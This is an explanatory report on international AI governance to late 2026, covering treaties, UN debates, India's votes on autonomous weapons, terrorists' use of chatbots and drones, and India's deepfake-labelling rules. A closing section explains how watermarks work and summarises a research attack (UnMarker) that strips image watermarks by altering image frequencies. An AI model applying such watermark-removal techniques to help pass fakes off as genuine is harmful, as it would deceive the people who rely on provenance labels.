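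Terrorists and weapons are again absent from PMINDIA (2026), but this is weaker evidence that Modi didn't mention them, because the source gives only a summary and some of his social media posts. His office's summary of the 2023 speech left out AI-equipped weapons although he had mentioned them. The 2026 summary also lists one of his requests as "regulatory guidelines", while his own post has "regulatory sandboxes", which are schemes that let companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, often with looser rules.

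### Global rules at the end of 2026

There is one binding international treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024. The treaty is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and any country may join. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not India.

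BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In October, the Dutch government's Treaty Database still listed no other ratifications in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the treaty still needed all three ratifications from members. The EU also declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through its own AI Act. Even the one binding agreement therefore depends heavily on laws within each jurisdiction, as the GPAI ministers had written in 2023.

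The United Nations has the broadest membership but has so far produced discussion and advice. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations (2026) describes as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing best practices, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The meeting ended with a summary by its two chairs, who observed four areas of "emerging convergence". Few governments would dispute the first two, which are that AI has great promise as well as wide implications, and that countries have very unequal access to it (UN Innovation Network, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

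The UN's scientific panel on AI was blunter in June, when it warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or "due to malicious ...", as quoted in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), a page from the UN's information centre for western Europe (UNRIC).

UN Secretary-General António Guterres later made a request much like Modi's. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Modi had also wanted a time limit but never named one. Guterres said that protections were still fragmented and that governments were too often "playing catch-up", according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News Service report published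 by allAfrica.

The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should work toward the framework and agree on common baselines for frontier AI and shared ways of evaluating risks. He also said that military AI capabilities were within reach of "both states and non-state armed groups", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Modi had linked frontier AI and armed groups three years earlier. Guterres also wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but countries had just extended their talks on those weapons by two years without agreeing on firm rules, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

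A vote that week showed that governments were far from agreement even on milder questions. Russia had introduced a draft resolution, limited to non-military uses, that affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI in development. A committee of the General Assembly approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, and the EU objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural, so not every vote against the draft reflected opposition to global rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so most of the year he gave governments will fall to his successor.

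## Have terrorists obtained AI weapons, and what has India done about deepfakes?

There appears to have been no well-documented case, up to the end of 2025, of a terrorist organisation using a weapon that selected its own targets, though terrorists have used ordinary AI tools and armed groups have attacked with drones for about a decade. India voted against the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons ten days after Modi's speech, but supported a later one in committee in November 2025. On deepfakes, the government first issued advice and then binding rules, and since February 2026 platforms in India have had to label realistic AI-generated content.

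### Chatbots and propaganda

Propaganda is the easiest use of AI for a terrorist group. After the attack on a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, Islamic State supporters circulated a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader. Anyone with a commercial video tool could have made it. Finding out whether such videos recruit anyone is much harder than making them.

In two American cases from 2025, attackers reportedly used AI for planning. In January, a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, which the FBI called terrorism. Investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

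There is good evidence that both men consulted a chatbot, because investigators had records of the chats. It is less clear whether the answers made much difference. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave the Las Vegas attacker publicly available information, along with warnings. As far as investigators said, neither man was acting for a terrorist organisation, and the FBI treated the Las Vegas explosion as a suicide. But the Palm Springs case is close to what Modi meant by terrorists getting access to AI tools.

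### Drones and autonomous weapons

Islamic State dropped explosives from modified commercial drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, but a person steered each drone and chose its target. Two later accusations in India also involved drones but not AI. In September 2024, police in the north-eastern state of Manipur said militants had dropped explosives from drones. After a car bomb exploded near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025, India's National Investigation Agency accused an alleged accomplice of modifying drones for attacks.

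Whether terrorists already had "AI-equipped weapons" when Modi spoke depends on what he meant. Many shop-bought drones can hold their position or fly a set route on their own. If that counts as AI, terrorists had such weapons years before he spoke. His warning makes more sense if he meant software that recognises or follows a target. Armies in Ukraine have used drones that can stay on a chosen target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and a terrorist group could capture, buy or copy one.

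The best-known report of an autonomous weapon in combat comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces on the side of the internationally recognised government had used Turkish-made drones, among other weapons, to pursue retreating fighters the year before. The panel said the drones had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a drone had picked a target by itself or killed anyone. Even if one did, the people using it were government-aligned forces rather than terrorists.

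Guterres's remark to the Security Council in November 2026, like Modi's 2023 warning, was about weapons armed groups could get, not ones they already had.

### India's votes at the United Nations

In October 2023, Austria introduced the draft of the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament. The draft already expressed concern about the spread of such weapons to non-state actors, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023*.

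The committee voted on 1 November, six weeks before Modi's speech, with separate votes on several paragraphs. Only India voted against the fourth paragraph of the preamble, which passed by 149 votes to 1 with 13 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). In the adopted resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), that paragraph contains the warning about "proliferation, including to non-State actors".

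This seems to conflict with Modi's speech, but India might have objected to something else in the paragraph, which also covers global security, a possible arms race and the danger that countries will go to war more readily. India did support another paragraph, on the humanitarian, legal and security concerns that AI and autonomy in weapons raise, so it did not deny that there was a problem.

India then voted against the whole draft, along with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia. On 22 December, the full General Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241, with only India, Belarus, Mali and Russia voting against (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

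| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| General Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Against |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Abstained |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | For |

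Voting for Resolution 78/241 would have placed little burden on India. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views from governments and others, write a report and put the subject on the next year's agenda. The resolution did not ban a weapon or open treaty negotiations, so a vote in favour would not have kept drones from terrorist groups.

### Why India objected

India explained its position most clearly a year later, when it abstained. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2024), its Permanent Mission to the UN argued that the subject belonged under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The treaty's members already had a group of government experts working on autonomous weapons, and India thought a second process in New York would duplicate that work.

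India also wanted the experts to agree first on what an autonomous weapon is. It opposed one paragraph of the 2024 draft for referring to "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement", and another because India thought the First Committee should not discuss human rights law or international criminal law. In 2023, India was the only country to vote against a paragraph that applied international law, including human rights law, to autonomous weapons.

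A reasonable argument for the CCW is that its experts decide by consensus, so any rules they agree on should have the support of the countries that build the weapons. A treaty without those countries might change very little. India also says the CCW balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns, which matters to a country with long and disputed borders. *India and the Global LAWS Debates* (Pradhan, 2025), a brief for an Indian defence institute, says India favours flexible, voluntary commitments that keep people accountable and respect the laws of war.

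This does not fully explain why India voted no. The United States, Japan, Australia, South Korea and Poland told the committee in 2023 that the CCW was the best or proper forum, yet all voted for the resolution. China had the same objection as India and abstained. Pakistan, which has a disputed border with India, supported the resolution and also wanted binding rules under the CCW.

Consensus also lets any one member block an agreement. Egypt complained in the same debate that the experts had made "quite minimal" progress because some countries believed they could keep their dominance in these technologies. Brazil, which had chaired the experts for two years, said countries that wanted to develop such weapons would rather understand what they can do before accepting strict rules. India may have been one of the countries Brazil had in mind, since Human Rights Watch listed it among the states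 investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons.

Russia told the committee that autonomous weapons help in fighting terrorists. A government that shared this view could consistently want the weapons for its own army while trying to keep them from armed groups, as most countries do with ordinary guns and missiles. This is probably the best defence of India against the charge that Modi said one thing and his diplomats did another. But it does not explain why India was alone in opposing a paragraph that included Modi's own concern.

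### India's change of position

In 2024 India went from opposing to abstaining. Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states also abstained in the General Assembly that year, according to Human Rights Watch.

In November 2025 India voted in the First Committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons. It thanked the sponsors for trying to meet its concerns, but abstained on a paragraph about human rights law (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote*, 2025). The warning about armed groups was now slightly broader, covering proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). India evidently could accept that language once other parts of the text had changed, which suggests the reference to armed groups was not its main objection in 2023.

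The same month, India supported a separate resolution on AI in the military domain. *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), from India's Permanent Mission to the UN, states that the country does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, where it considers the laws of war to apply.

The General Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Neither total shows how India voted.

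Meanwhile, the CCW talks that India preferred made some progress. The experts had been drafting what an agreement might contain since 2024, and by September 2026 more than 70 countries considered the draft a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons on 5 September. India had asked for this sort of common definition.

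The next step, the extension of the talks in November, was less impressive. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

### Would an arms treaty stop terrorists?

A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind governments but not terrorists. It could still make the weapons harder for terrorists to steal or buy if it led armies to make fewer and guard them better. It would do little to stop a group from adding software to a commercial drone.

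Export controls are more directly relevant to Modi's warning. India has not joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common rules for international sales of conventional weapons. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, it abstained in committee on the General Assembly's resolutions about the treaty. It told the committee that its national controls were strong and already met the treaty's aims. India also takes part in the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate their controls on exports of arms and of technology with military uses.

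A country can therefore stay outside the treaty and still be careful about exports. Cuba, another abstainer, complained in 2023 that the treaty does not prohibit transfers to unauthorised non-state actors. If Cuba is right, the treaty fails to address part of the problem that Modi described. India could have used its votes and speeches to ask for that prohibition, but its statements on the treaty in these years focus on its own controls and defence interests.

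### Deepfakes in the 2024 election

India's parliamentary election, held from April to June 2024, was the first large test of Modi's warning about deepfakes. Some were plainly deceptive, such as videos that appeared to show the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Modi. Both men complained to the police.

But the parties also used AI widely. The DMK, which governed Tamil Nadu at the time, used an AI likeness of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who had died in 2018. Modi's own party, the BJP, used AI to translate his speeches into other Indian languages. Campaigns also paid for phone calls that used a copy of a politician's voice to address voters, sometimes by name. *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes* (Christopher and Bansal, 2024) reported more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began.

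Such a call is a deepfake even if the politician has approved it. It may lead voters to believe that a minister has phoned them in person, though the politician is not a victim. A label would help and would be technically easy for the campaign to add.

The available research suggests that AI fakes were a small part of what people saw. *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) examined 1,858 messages that had gone viral on WhatsApp in India and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen, or about 1%. The sample was not representative of the whole country, and a count of messages cannot show how many votes a single convincing fake might change. Still, the finding gives little support to Modi's warning of a big crisis.

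In one of the most serious cases of the campaign, someone used ordinary editing on a video of the home minister, Amit Shah, to make it seem that he wanted to abolish quotas for disadvantaged groups. The police made several arrests. Because the editing didn't require AI, a watermark in an AI tool would not have helped.

In May 2024 the Election Commission told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. On the same day, Modi shared an animated video of himself dancing on stage and wrote that he had enjoyed it. Six months earlier he had cited the garba video as an example of the danger of deepfakes.

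### From advisories to rules

The government first issued advisories, which remind companies of existing law or tell them how officials interpret it. In November 2023, after the Mandanna video, the information technology ministry reminded social media companies to remove reported deepfakes within 36 hours. In December, two weeks after Modi's speech, it told them to explain to users which content was illegal.

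The ministry went much further in an advisory of 1 March 2024, which told companies to get the government's permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. This resembled the testing and deployment protocols Modi had requested at the GPAI summit, but it came from one government and included almost no detail about the tests. Start-ups and investors objected, and Chandrasekhar said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. Two weeks later the ministry replaced it and dropped the need for permission, but still asked companies to label AI-generated content that could deceive people, or embed an identifier in it.

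Since 20 February 2026, India's IT Rules have required labels on "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video created or altered with a computer so that it seems real. The government published draft amendments in October 2025 and announced the final version on 10 February 2026. The rules exempt routine editing, such as colour correction, if it does not mislead.

Services that let people make such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata or an identifier that helps trace its origin. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic uploads. Platforms may not let users remove the labels. A company that knowingly ignores these duties can lose its protection from liability for what its users post.

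The draft had required a label to cover at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of an audio clip. The government removed the figure after companies complained that it was rigid. This was sensible, since a label that had to fill a fixed share of the screen could ruin a harmless advertisement without making a forged speech much easier to detect.

The government also cut the time platforms have to remove illegal content after an official or court order from 36 hours to three. For complaints about intimate images, including sexual deepfakes, it cut the deadline from 24 hours to two. Fast removal can help victims, because a video may reach millions of people within a day. But three hours leaves little time to check whether an order is lawful or a video is satire. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, warned that the deadlines would rule out meaningful human review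 and push platforms to remove too much. That risk is greater for political content than for intimate images, where the harm is clearer and the public seldom has an interest in keeping the material online.

### How watermarks work and fail

The simplest watermark is a visible label, which almost anyone can crop out. Metadata is information stored in the file with the picture, such as which program made it and when. A company can sign this record cryptographically so that others can detect changes, but a screenshot doesn't include the record, and many websites delete it when a user uploads a file.

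An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. An image generator adds one by making changes across the picture that are too small for people to notice, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A detector with the key can test whether the pattern is stronger than chance would explain. For text, the program is slightly more likely to choose certain words over others that would work equally well, and the detector checks whether those words appear more often than expected. Short texts are harder to test because they contain few words to count, and paraphrasing can remove the pattern.

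Invisible watermarks survive some cropping and compression, but a determined person can often defeat them. Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, attacked several image watermarks without the keys or access to the detectors. They altered the image frequencies that have to carry a robust watermark's signal. Detectors then found even the most resistant watermark they tested no more than 43% of the time.

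Platforms also have to show the information to users. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* tested eight social media platforms by uploading an AI-generated video that carried standard metadata about its origin. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

India's rules address this second failure by making platforms responsible for labels. The rules are much less effective against a forger who runs a downloaded model with no watermark, because the platform has to recognise the fake from its content alone. A missing watermark also doesn't prove that a video is genuine, since the garba clip had none and did not show Modi.
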